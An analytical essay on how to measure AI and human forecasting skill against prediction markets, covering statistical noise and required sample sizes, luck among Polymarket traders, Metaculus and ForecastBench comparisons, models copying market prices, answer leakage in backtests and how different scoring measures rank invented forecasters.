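Suppose a contract costs $0.50 and the event's true probability is 0.65. A forecaster who says 0.65 is giving the best possible forecast. If the event happens, its Brier penalty is 0.1275 smaller than the market's, and if it doesn't, its penalty is 0.1725 larger. Weighted by their probabilities, these differences give the forecaster an average edge of 0.0225 per question. Each difference is more than five times that edge, and the forecaster still scores worse than the market on about 35% of such questions. Its edge becomes visible only over many questions, and a tester can estimate in advance roughly how many.

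### The noise in one question

In the usual notation,

edge on one question = (q − x)² − (p − x)² = q² − p² + 2(p − q)x

Only the outcome x is uncertain, and its variance is π(1 − π). Multiplying x by 2(p − q) multiplies the variance by the square of that number. So, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show,

variance of the edge = 4π(1 − π)(p − q)²

In the example, the variance is 0.0205, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.143. The standard error of an average over n independent questions is the standard deviation divided by √n. After 100 questions like this one, the standard error is 0.0143, so a true edge of 0.0225 is only 1.6 standard errors above zero.

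### From noise to sample size

Testers usually accept a 5% chance of crediting skill to a forecaster who has none, and want an 80% chance of detecting skill that exists. For the first, the measured edge has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. For the second, the true edge has to be another 0.842 standard errors above that. The two add up to 2.487, which gives

n = 2.487² × 4π(1 − π)(p − q)² / edge²

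Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume the events have close to even chances and that forecasts differ from prices by 0.15, which simplifies the formula to 0.139 / edge².

| True edge over the market | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of questions needed. The edge in the 0.02 row is also hard to achieve. A forecaster whose probabilities differ from the price by 0.15 and are always exactly right has an edge of 0.15², or 0.0225. The figure of about 350 questions therefore applies to a forecaster that is right in nearly all its disagreements with the market. If its probabilities are exactly right but only 0.05 from the price, the edge is 0.0025 and the test needs about 2,500 questions.

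Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula implies that the standard error grows when a forecaster disagrees strongly with the market, although they write that it shrinks. Strong disagreement helps a forecaster who is right because the edge grows with the square of the disagreement, while the standard error grows only in proportion to it. They also suggest scoring only the questions on which the forecaster meaningfully disagrees with the price, but this would hardly change the conclusion about whether the forecaster has skill. A question on which the forecaster copies the price adds nothing to the total edge or its variance, so leaving it out raises the average edge and the standard error by the same factor.

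### Foresight Arena's leaderboard

The simulated results below cover Foresight Arena's first 50 rounds, about 350 questions per forecaster. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as far from zero as the one shown, in either direction, if the forecaster's true edge were zero.

| Simulated forecaster | Edge over the market | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Claude Opus 4.5" | +0.0049 | 0.0036 | 0.18 |
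| "GPT-5.2" | +0.0041 | 0.0037 | 0.28 |
| "Gemini 3 Pro" | +0.0034 | 0.0035 | 0.33 |
| "Grok 4.1" | −0.0015 | 0.0017 | 0.40 |
| "GLM-4.7" | −0.0077 | 0.0038 | 0.05 |

None of the positive edges is statistically significant. The top three forecasters probably did have real information, since the simulation built them from the events' true probabilities, but 350 questions weren't enough to show it. If the best forecaster's true edge is 0.0049, the test had only about a 40% chance of detecting it.

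The standard errors are about half what they would be if forecasts typically differed from the price by 0.15, so the simulated forecasts must typically have been about 0.07 from the price. At that distance, a test would need about 1,200 questions to detect an edge of 0.0049, rather than the 5,800 the general formula gives. The required sample size depends heavily on the assumed distance, so it is better to estimate the noise from the forecasts themselves.

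The variance formula also works for comparing two forecasters if the rival's forecast replaces the price. The top two forecasters' scores here differ by 0.0008. If their forecasts typically differ by 0.05, it would take about 24,000 questions to show that the first is really better.

### Win rates and profits

For a win rate, the noise in one bet is simply the variance of the outcome. Suppose someone buys contracts at $0.95 that really pay out 96% of the time. Showing that the win rate is above the break-even rate of 95% takes

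2.487² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.01² ≈ 2,900 bets

At ten bets a day, that takes more than nine months. By the same formula, someone who pays $0.50 for contracts with a 55% chance of winning needs about 620 bets. Someone who pays $0.10 for contracts with a 15% chance needs only about 220, despite losing 85% of them. So buyers of favourites, who have the most impressive win rates, may need the longest records to show skill.

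If every bet is one contract at the same price, profit gives the same information as the win rate. For a forecaster who is exactly right, profit on equal-sized bets takes about a quarter as many questions as the Brier edge to become significant. With forecasts 0.15 from the price, that means roughly 70 questions instead of 275. Profit is an easier test to pass because a forecaster on the right side of the price makes money on average even when its probabilities are worse than the market's.

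Unequal bets soon destroy that advantage. A $1 bet on a fair $0.05 contract wins $19 or loses $1, with a variance of 19. A $1 bet on a fair $0.95 contract wins about 5 cents or loses $1, with a variance of 0.053. One longshot bet therefore adds as much variance as 361 bets on favourites. Suppose a program with no skill bets $1 on each of 100 favourites and five longshots. It has a 77% chance of losing all five longshot bets, which would typically leave it about $5 down. Otherwise at least one longshot pays $20, and the program typically finishes $15 or more ahead, a return of 14% on $105. Five of the 105 bets therefore decide the result. Similarly, six trades made most of the profit in the live trial by Gu and colleagues.

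If prices are fair, a bettor with no skill will on average finish with the starting balance, whatever the staking rule. The chance of multiplying the money by M therefore can't be greater than 1/M, or the average would be too high. For example, such a bettor has at most a 1 in 20 chance of growing an account twentyfold. The account in Gu and colleagues' trial grew 1.8-fold, and a bettor with no skill could have up to a 55% chance of that. The bettor would have to aim for exactly that target to have a 55% chance, and someone making many small bets would reach it less often.

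### Lucky winners on Polymarket

Researchers can also check for luck in records that contain no forecasts, by working out how each account would have done if it had picked sides at random. *Prediction Market Accuracy* (Gomez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung, 2026) does this using data on 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025.

*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes the method. The researchers kept each account's events, contracts, stakes, prices and timing, but randomised whether it bought or sold. They flipped all of an account's trades on one event together, because buying "Trump wins" and buying "Harris loses" amount to the same bet. They repeated this 10,000 times per account and classed the account as a skilled winner if fewer than 5% of the random versions did as well as the real one.

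About 3.1% of accounts passed. Another 29% made money without passing, and the researchers call these lucky winners. About 68%, nearly all the rest, lost money. LeCompte also reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that the skilled winners and market makers together took just over 30% of all profits. The lucky winners took the remaining 69%. According to The Jerusalem Post, only 12% of the accounts with the largest profits beat the random benchmark, and about 60% of the lucky winners later lost money. That 60% is only slightly better than the 68% for accounts in general, so making a profit without passing was a weak predictor of an account's later results.

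The pass rate of 3.1% doesn't show that anyone is skilled, since up to 5% of accounts that picked sides at random would also pass. Repeated success is better evidence. Of the accounts that passed on one part of their events, 44% passed again on the rest, compared with about 10% in studies of mutual-fund managers. If every account that passed had just been lucky, about 5% would have passed again, so at least two in five must have been doing something better than picking sides at random.

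Persistence may not reflect forecasting skill, however. Suppose an account with no skill buys one fair $0.95 contract on each of ten events. There is a 60% chance that all ten pay out, for a gain of 50 cents. A random version of the account would have to take the same side on all ten events to do as well, which happens one time in 1,024, so the account passes the test easily. It then has a 60% chance of passing again on ten new events, which is higher than the 44% persistence in the study. Meanwhile, a skilled buyer of longshots needs at least five winners to pass, because a random version takes the right side on four winners one time in 16. If each longshot has a 15% chance, getting five winners takes about 33 bets on average. If the method works as Nechepurenko describes, some of the winners classed as skilled may just be people who buy favourites.

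The comparison with mutual funds also favors the traders, because the researchers held out events at random instead of testing accounts on a later period. Someone who backed Republicans everywhere in 2024 would have done well in both halves of the data. Akey and colleagues followed traders from month to month and found only modest persistence in their performance.

Failing the test doesn't prove luck either. Three accounts bet on Maduro's removal just before the American operation in Venezuela. The study classifies them as lucky winners because one event can't establish skill, even if the traders knew the result in advance. Nechepurenko reports that the main analysis requires at least ten events per account, but the published shares are consistent with a count of all 1.72 million accounts, so it's unclear how many had records long enough to judge. The team hasn't released its code or its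 account labels.

Gomez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of accounts earn profits persistently. But fewer than half of the accounts that passed his test once passed it again, so the share he can show to be persistent is probably closer to 1.5%.

### Professionals against bots

The comparison between human and AI forecasters on Metaculus has the same problem with noise. Metaculus pits a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best bots and reports a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

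100 × ln(a / b)

where a is the probability that the bot team gave to what happened, and b is the probability that the professionals gave to it. This is the bots' log-score edge over the professionals, times 100. If the professionals gave 0.80 and the bots gave 0.79, the bots score −1.3. If the bots gave 0.655, they score −20. The table gives the averages from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

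| Season | Bots' average score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to +2.4 |

The professionals led in all five seasons. In the second quarter of 2025 their lead had a p-value of 0.00001, but in spring 2026 it was 0.247, which Metaculus considers too weak to confirm that they were ahead. The spring interval implies a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the true gap is 1.25 points, Metaculus would need about 13 seasons of that length for an 80% chance of detecting it.

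The bots' improvement is much easier to establish, because their score rose by almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, about four standard errors. The earlier decline from −8.9 to −20.0 was only about 1.7 standard errors, so Metaculus was right to see no clear trend in it at the time.

In Wilson's results for summer 2026, the teams were 0.26 points per question apart, with a p-value of 0.935. This suggests a two-sided test with a standard error of about 3 points. The result is therefore compatible with a true gap of about six points in either direction, roughly the difference between forecasts of 0.80 and 0.75. It is also compatible with equality, which would fit the Forecasting Research Institute's view in July that the best AIs had likely caught up with superforecasters. But the test can show equality only to within its margin of error, which is wide.

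### Questions that share a cause

The sample sizes so far assume that questions are independent. Suppose instead that they come in groups of m, such as seven states in one election, and that the forecaster's edges on any two questions in a group have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average edge is then larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If questions come in groups of seven with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the number needed rises by a factor of 2.8. A set of 350 such questions carries as much information as 125 independent ones, and detecting an edge of 0.02 takes nearly 1,000. If the correlation is close to 1, seven questions provide little more information than one. That was roughly the case with the seven battleground states in 2024, all of which Trump won.

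Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate their standard errors from 50 round averages instead of 350 single questions, which accounts for correlation between questions in the same round but not between rounds. Because they choose the most heavily traded markets, one war or election could dominate the questions for weeks. They recommend treating correlated questions as a block in such cases.

### The best of many entrants

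A 5% test wrongly passes one unskilled forecaster in 20, so about 14 of the 274 bots in Metaculus's summer tournament would pass even if none had an edge over some reference. Metaculus reports 173 bots and 297 scored questions for spring. If those bots had no edge and differed from the reference by 0.15, the luckiest would be expected to show an apparent edge of about 0.023, or about 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is larger than the 0.02 edge that takes 350 questions to detect. Many bots run on the same few models and make similar mistakes, so in practice they behave like a smaller field and the luckiest one stands out less.

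To account for a larger field, an organiser can divide the 5% false-positive rate among the entrants. With 274 entrants, this raises the number of questions needed to detect an edge of 0.02 from about 350 to about 1,100. The organiser can use fewer questions by picking the winner on one set and testing it alone on a new set, where about 350 are again enough.

Splitting results into categories also creates more chances for a lucky winner. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report the best of their five forecasters in each of six subjects and call the pattern of specialisation "real and detectable". The largest edge was +0.0148, for the forecaster labelled Claude Opus 4.5 on about 84 cryptocurrency questions. That is about two standard errors above zero, which is as high as we would expect the best of 30 results (five forecasters in six subjects) to be if no forecaster had any edge.

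A high rank in a large field can reflect participation more than skill. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 entrants in the platform's Summer 2025 Cup, in the top 7%. But it also came 37th among the 51 entrants who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. Everyone who finished ahead of it was therefore in that active group, and most of the entrants it beat were not.

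Published records make the selection worse because failures rarely get published. The founder in Alexander's account said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million, a 57,000-fold gain. At fair prices, the chance of a gain that large is at most 1 in 57,000. But if 57,000 people each started with $35 and bet until they had $2 million or nothing, about one of them would be expected to succeed by luck, and only that person would have a success to report. The founder may well have a skilled AI, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many others tried, which nobody has counted.

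A blockchain keeps a single forecaster from deleting its bad rounds, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that this prevents selective reporting. But anyone can register, so a developer could enter 20 forecasters under different addresses and advertise the best. If none of them had any edge and their errors were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed a test at the 5% significance level. The other 19 results would stay on the public record, but nothing there would have to link them to the same developer.

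## Can a good Brier score mislead too?

A Brier score depends on which questions are asked, even when there are enough of them to make it precise. As Murphy's decomposition shows, a forecaster who always states the base rate b scores b(1 − b), which is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 when 5% of events happen and 0.25 when half of them do. So a forecaster with no information about individual events looks about five times as accurate on the rare events as on those that happen half the time.

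### Rare events and easy questions

Paleka and colleagues show how this distorts an average. Their example mixes 50 questions about events that each have a 5% chance with 50 about events that each have a 50% chance.

| Forecaster | Brier score, rare events | Brier score, even chances | Brier score, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rates | 0.0475 | 0.25 | 0.149 |
| Foresees every rare event | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
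| Does better on even chances | 0.0475 | 0.15 | 0.099 |

Foreseeing every rare event would take great skill, but it would improve the Brier score by only 0.0475 per rare-event question. Doing moderately better on the other questions would improve the overall score more.

The benchmark by Li and colleagues contains 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions on nine subjects. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onward, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics, 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports. The overall scores of the four Claude models differed by at most 0.009, so Li and colleagues concluded that the subject matters far more than the model.

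However, the gaps between subjects may show little about what the models are good at. Li and colleagues compared every model with a single base rate for the whole period, which scored 0.216. Claude Opus 4.1 scored much better than that on weather, at 0.123, but Polymarket's daily temperature contracts come in groups of 7 to 11, and exactly one in each group pays out. Giving every contract in a group the same chance would score between 0.083 and 0.122. If the study's weather questions were mostly of this kind, Claude Opus 4.1 did no better than someone who knew only how many contracts were in each group.

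### Skill scores

Meteorologists deal with this problem by dividing by the score of a reference forecast:

skill score = 1 − forecaster's Brier score / reference's Brier score

A skill score of 100% means perfect foresight, and 0% means no better than the reference. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.1's overall Brier score of 0.183 gives it a skill score of 15% over the base rate, and the small model Qwen 7B, at 0.234, has a skill score of −8%.

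The skill score depends on the choice of reference. In Paleka and colleagues' mixed set, 27.5% of the events happen, so forecasting 0.275 for every question would score 0.199. A forecaster who gives 0.05 for every rare event and 0.50 for the rest scores 0.149. Measured against the single base rate, that forecaster has a skill of 25% just from telling the two kinds of question apart. Measured against a separate base rate for each kind, the same forecaster has no skill.

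Even with separate base rates, the order of averaging can change which forecaster ranks higher. If a tester computes a skill score for each half of the set and averages the two, the forecaster who foresees the rare events gets 50% and the one who does better on even chances gets 20%. If the tester averages the Brier scores first and then computes one skill score from the averages, the forecasters get 16% and 34%, respectively. Which ranking is more useful depends on how much the reader cares about rare events.

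Skill scores are also unreliable in small samples. If a test has 20 questions with a 5% base rate, there is a 36% chance that none of the events happens. In that case the base-rate forecast scores 0.0025, while a forecast of 0.10 on every question scores 0.01, for a skill of −300%, even though it is only five percentage points too high. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) therefore subtracts scores instead of dividing them, following a 2019 study by Wheatcroft that found the ratio biased and fragile in small samples.

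### When forecasters answer different questions

When forecasters answer different sets of questions, the simplest remedy is to compare them only on the questions they both answered. Li and colleagues did this for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its predecessor, because Sonnet 4.6 gave a usable answer to only 1,152 of the 1,502 later questions in their test. The gap between the two models hardly changed, from 0.003 to 0.004. Without this restriction, though, a model whose missing answers were mostly to hard questions would have looked better than it was.

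ForecastBench can't always compare forecasters on the same questions, because it has run since 2024 and new models answer new questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes how the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. For questions generated from data series, a statistical model jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill.

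Suppose an old model and a new model have no questions in common, but a third model answered both sets. On the old model's questions, the old model scores 0.10 and the third model 0.12. On the new model's questions, the new model scores 0.17 and the third model 0.20. The old model has the better raw score, but it beat the third model by 0.02, while the new model beat the third model by 0.03. Adjusting for the third model's scores therefore puts the new model ahead by 0.01.

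This works only if the third model was equally good on both sets. If it did worse on the later questions because its training had ended long before, those questions would look harder than they were, and the new model would get too much credit. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, leaves models out of the estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. In the institute's simulations, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.64 for the raw Brier score.

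For questions taken from forecasting platforms and markets, ForecastBench measures difficulty by the Brier penalty of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. It subtracts that penalty from the forecaster's, so a negative result means the forecaster beat the market. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered a set of market questions, 57 of which have resolved. Their median forecast had a penalty of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so they beat the market by 0.0173.

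The leaderboard doesn't show this number directly. It adds the market's average score over all resolved questions, then converts the total to what Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On the index, always forecasting 0.5 scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, then corrected the claim after readers objected. On a single question, the index equals 100 × (1 − absolute error), which rewards forecasts of 0 or 1. The distortion is small over hundreds of questions, and the index doesn't change the ranking.

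The added average changes the headline numbers. Dominus points out that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and the outcomes hadn't changed. The market's average score had risen by 37% as harder questions joined the pool. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* used the April figures to argue that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters' (0.059 against 0.039). With August's average, the same difference of 0.020, which is the part that reflects the forecasters, would make the AI's error 33% larger.

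### Copying the price

A model that sees the market price can repeat it and get the market's score. Most models in ForecastBench's main tournament receive each question's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues reported in October 2025 that GPT-4.5 led the AIs on market questions, although several newer models had joined the benchmark. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions and differed from it by a median of half a percentage point. Bastani and colleagues wrote that staying close to the price works but shows little about a model's abilities, and pointed readers to a separate leaderboard for models that get no prices.

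The institute also runs some of its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus compared the results and worked out the score of a program that only copies. These are Brier Indexes on market questions in August 2026, so higher is better:

| Forecaster | Edge over the price on the due date | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's best system | +0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | +0.0173 | 75.6 |
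| A copy of the price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| A copy of the price from ten days earlier | −0.0076 | 70.9 |
| Institute's models with the price (median) | n/a | 68.1 |
| Institute's models without the price (median) | n/a | 51.5 |

Without the price, the institute's models did barely better than answering 0.5 to every question. In run-by-run comparisons, seeing the price typically raised their score by 15.7 points, slightly less than the gap between the two medians. But their adjustments to the price made it worse on average, so they would have scored higher by repeating it unchanged.

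Dominus tested 527 forecasters and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, while none was significantly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. The essay describes these 442 as worse than the price they were given, which overstates the result. The test uses the price on the due date, which is ten days more recent than the one in the models' instructions, so a forecaster that copied the price it was given would still trail by 0.0076. In the fairer comparison, 75% of the entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than a copy of the price they saw.

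Subtracting the market's score from everyone's doesn't remove copiers from the top of a ranking. If all the forecasters answer the same questions, the subtraction shifts every score by the same amount. Vaticinus Research confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, where ranking by edge and by Brier score gave the same order. The subtraction does give the scores a zero point, so a reader can see that the top model has no edge.

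Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, also measured how much the models' forecasts add to the price. It predicted the outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and the model's forecast together, and recorded the improvement in log score. For the institute's runs of leading models, the improvement was about 0.001 per question and didn't grow between 2024 and 2026. That would typically raise the probability given to the actual outcome from 0.500 to 0.5005. For the 2024 superforecasters, the improvement was about 0.09, which would raise it from 0.50 to about 0.55.

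The superforecasters' figure comes from one round with 56 market questions, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The models' result is more certain because it is based on about 371,000 forecasts, but it applies mostly to standard models with simple prompts. Systems that outside developers built to do their own research did slightly better, though Vaticinus Research calls that evidence fragile.

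### Have AIs passed the superforecasters?

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The best, from the startup Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute considers that result more meaningful. Questions generated from data series suit AI models, which can look up a lot of data and work out base rates, while market questions often call for judgment about one-off events.

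Within days, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, published a reply titled *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in 2024, in which people worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts, and Good Judgment cites research in which teams consistently beat individuals. It also questioned whether all the market questions require much judgment, citing one on whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Finally, it complained that the institute hadn't said whether the leading systems were copying market prices, as GPT-4.5 had done.

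The copying objection is weaker than it sounds. A system that only copied the market price would have an edge of zero, and Dominus puts Cassi's at 0.022, with a confidence interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. Cassi's system may still start from the price, and the name of an earlier entry, ensemble_2_crowdadj, suggests an adjustment involving the crowd's forecast. But the superforecasters saw prices too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

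The objection about the old baseline is stronger. The superforecasters beat prices from July 2024, while Cassi beat later prices on other questions. Comparing their edges assumes the prices were equally hard to beat. Cassi's edge is more impressive if prices have become more accurate since 2024, and less impressive if the later questions came from thinner markets. Several of the platforms aren't real-money exchanges. Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus collects forecasts without bets.

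The ranking is also too close to show that Cassi forecasts better than the superforecasters. Its edge is larger than theirs by 0.0047, about 0.4 standard errors. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a p-value of 0.41 for the overall comparison and said the results fit parity better than outperformance. It also said its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

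Good Judgment would prefer that people and AIs answer the same questions at the same time, under the same rules. Metaculus does this, and in July Good Judgment cited the large lead of Metaculus's professionals over the bots. That lead was large until mid-2025 but had almost disappeared by spring 2026. In Wilson's results for summer 2026, the team of the ten best bots was again nearly level with the professionals' team, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* replies that Metaculus's professionals aren't its superforecasters, who work as teams. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) instead argues that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

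According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), its forecasters beat Polymarket on 16 races the day before the election, scoring 0.086 against 0.101. Both sides forecast the same questions on the same day, so question difficulty can't explain the gap. But the superforecasters gave the Democrats a higher chance than Polymarket did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and all four won, so much of the gap may come from one correct lean toward the Democrats. The size of the gap also depends on how many safe races are in the set. Adding 16 that both sides called almost perfectly would roughly halve both scores and the difference between them.

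### Tests on past events

Backtests can leak answers, unlike ForecastBench and Metaculus, so a good Brier score on a backtest may reflect memory or a lucky search result. Paleka and colleagues collected examples of several kinds of leaks.

A model can sometimes deduce the answer to a test question from the fact that the question has already been resolved. Suppose a question written in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that gets this question in a 2025 test can deduce that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could have recorded a yes yet. In one dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions concerned events that had resolved early, and in another, at least 10% were trivial for this kind of reason. If a model that scores 0.100 can deduce a tenth of the answers this way, its score improves to about 0.090. That improvement is half of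 the 0.020 gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025.

Questions that researchers write afterward from news reports can also leak their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that dataset.

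Search engines leak answers despite date limits. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, with results limited to dates before October 2024, and got a page dated 14 January that already mentioned the prize. Even pages that really are old can leak information, because the engine seems to rank them by what people came to care about later. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned articles on American electoral politics, although few people would have linked the date with politics before the 2021 attack on the Capitol. One of those results was misdated. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute.

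A model's training data can also extend past its stated cutoff. GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. After the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described the meeting of 15 November. Paleka and colleagues can't be sure that this is a leak, because press reports in October had discussed a possible visit and the date could have been a guess.

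The benchmark by Li and colleagues has a related flaw. They treat questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onward as later than the training of all four Claude models, but they list a January 2026 cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its training data may include seven months of the answers. This doesn't seem to have helped it much, since it scored slightly worse than Sonnet 4.5. Still, the Metaculus review *AI forecasting in 2026* rightly cautions against trusting claims of parity with superforecasters that are based on tests of past events.

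### How much room is left?

A gap of 0.02 between two Brier scores matters more when the best achievable score is close to both. Bastani and colleagues compared GPT-4.5's score of 0.101 with the superforecasters' 0.081. Always saying 0.5 scores 0.25 and perfect foresight scores 0, so the superforecasters had covered 68% of that distance and GPT-4.5 had covered 60%. But nobody can expect to reach 0, because every expected score includes π(1 − π), where π is the event's true probability, and no forecaster can reduce that part. If the best achievable score on those questions were 0.06, GPT-4.5 would be 0.041 from it, about twice as far as the superforecasters at 0.021.

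Nobody knows where that limit is. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes an argument that it is close. In a 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film box-office takings. If large crowds with money at stake improve so little on a simple model, the remaining error may be chance.

Astral Codex Ten replies that sports leagues try to keep results uncertain, for example with salary caps and drafts that even out the teams. On Metaculus, where most of the questions are geopolitical, the professionals beat the base rate by 0.13 in Brier score, about three times the corresponding gap in sports. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated the point about sports and rechecked the 37% of games between a winning team and a losing one. The markets still had only a small advantage. The reply is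 more convincing on geopolitics, where anyone who follows the news can be nearly certain of some answers.

Astral Codex Ten then guesses how much AI forecasting might improve, based on rough comparisons with past advances, including the progress of chess programs since they first beat the human champion. It estimates that the best possible AI would assign an average probability of between 54% and 62% to events that a market prices at 50% and that do happen. If that AI is calibrated and half of the events happen, its Brier score would beat the market's by half the gap between that average and 50%, or between 0.02 and 0.06. The blog describes its arithmetic as rough.

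Forecasters have less room to beat the market where prices are already near 0 or 1, as about half of those on ForecastBench are. At an accurate price of 0.05, the market's expected penalty is 0.0475, so even a forecaster who always knew the outcome could beat it by only that much on average. If the total room is about 0.02, the 0.0047 gap between Cassi and the superforecasters is nearly a quarter of it, which would be a large difference in skill. We can't yet tell from ForecastBench whether the difference is real, because the margin of error on each of their edges is about 0.017.

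## Which measures should a test of an AI forecaster report?

Nobody knows how skilled a real AI forecaster is, so real results can't show which measures rank forecasters correctly. Invented forecasters are more useful because we choose what each one knows. Suppose four of them answer the same long list of questions. Half the questions are about favourites, whose market price and true probability are both 0.90. The other half have a price of 0.50, but the true probability is 0.70 for half of these and 0.30 for the rest. Only a forecaster with information about the events can tell those two kinds apart.

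- The copier repeats the market price.
- The favourite buyer says 0.99 for the favourites and 0.50 for the rest.
- The informed forecaster states the true probability every time.
- The exaggerator has the same information, but says 0.95 instead of 0.70 and 0.05 instead of 0.30. For the favourites it says 0.90.

Each one buys a single contract whenever it thinks the contract is worth more than its price, and holds it until the event resolves. There are no fees. These are the averages over many questions:

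| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Win rate | Average price paid | Profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0.170 | 0.509 | 0 | no bets | n/a | $0 |
| Favourite buyer | 0.174 | 0.581 | 0.045 | 90% | $0.90 | $0 |
| Informed forecaster | 0.150 | 0.468 | 0 | 70% | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| Exaggerator | 0.181 | 0.630 | 0.125 | 70% | $0.50 | $0.20 |

### How the measures rank them

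The favourite buyer has the highest win rate because it buys contracts that pay out 90% of the time. It pays $0.90 for each one, so with Polymarket's 0.05 fee rate it would lose about half a cent per contract on average. The copier never disagrees with the market, so it has no win rate, although its forecasts are better than the favourite buyer's.

The informed forecaster and the exaggerator tie for the highest profit because they buy the same contracts. The tie correctly reflects that both know something the market doesn't. But when the exaggerator says 5%, the event happens 30% of the time, so an insurer who relied on that 5% would set its premiums far too low. The copier and the favourite buyer both make zero profit, although the favourite buyer gives a 1% chance to outcomes that happen 10% of the time.

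The informed forecaster has the best Brier score, followed by the copier, the favourite buyer and the exaggerator. On the questions priced at 0.50, the exaggerator's information could improve its score by 0.04 per question relative to the market's, but its forecasts are 0.25 from the true probabilities, which worsens its score by 0.25², or 0.0625. It would have beaten the market with forecasts of 0.89 and 0.11 instead of 0.95 and 0.05.

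The log score ranks the forecasters in the same order, but the gaps between them differ. Under the Brier score, the favourite buyer's mistake worsens its score by 0.004, about a fifth of the informed forecaster's 0.020 gain over the market. Under the log score, the mistake worsens its score by 0.072, almost twice the informed forecaster's gain of 0.041. Which score is more reasonable depends on whether it matters to the user that a 10% risk is forecast as 1%.

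Calibration error is zero for both the copier and the informed forecaster, so it is a poor way to choose between them, but it does identify the two overconfident forecasters.

It's debatable whether the copier should rank above the exaggerator. Anyone who used the raw forecasts would do better with the copier's. But shrinking the gap between each of the exaggerator's forecasts and the price to 4/9 of its size would turn 0.95 into 0.70 and 0.05 into 0.30, which are the informed forecaster's answers. No adjustment to the copier's forecasts could produce those answers. A reader would need the exaggerator's score to see that its forecasts are worse than the price, and its calibration curve to see that they can be corrected.

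### Save a probability and a price for every question

A test should save the forecaster's probability for each question, when it gave that probability, and the market price at that time. Once the events resolve, anyone can calculate every measure in the table, including roughly what a given staking rule would have earned. Nobody can work out the probabilities from the trading records alone, because the informed forecaster and the exaggerator have identical records.

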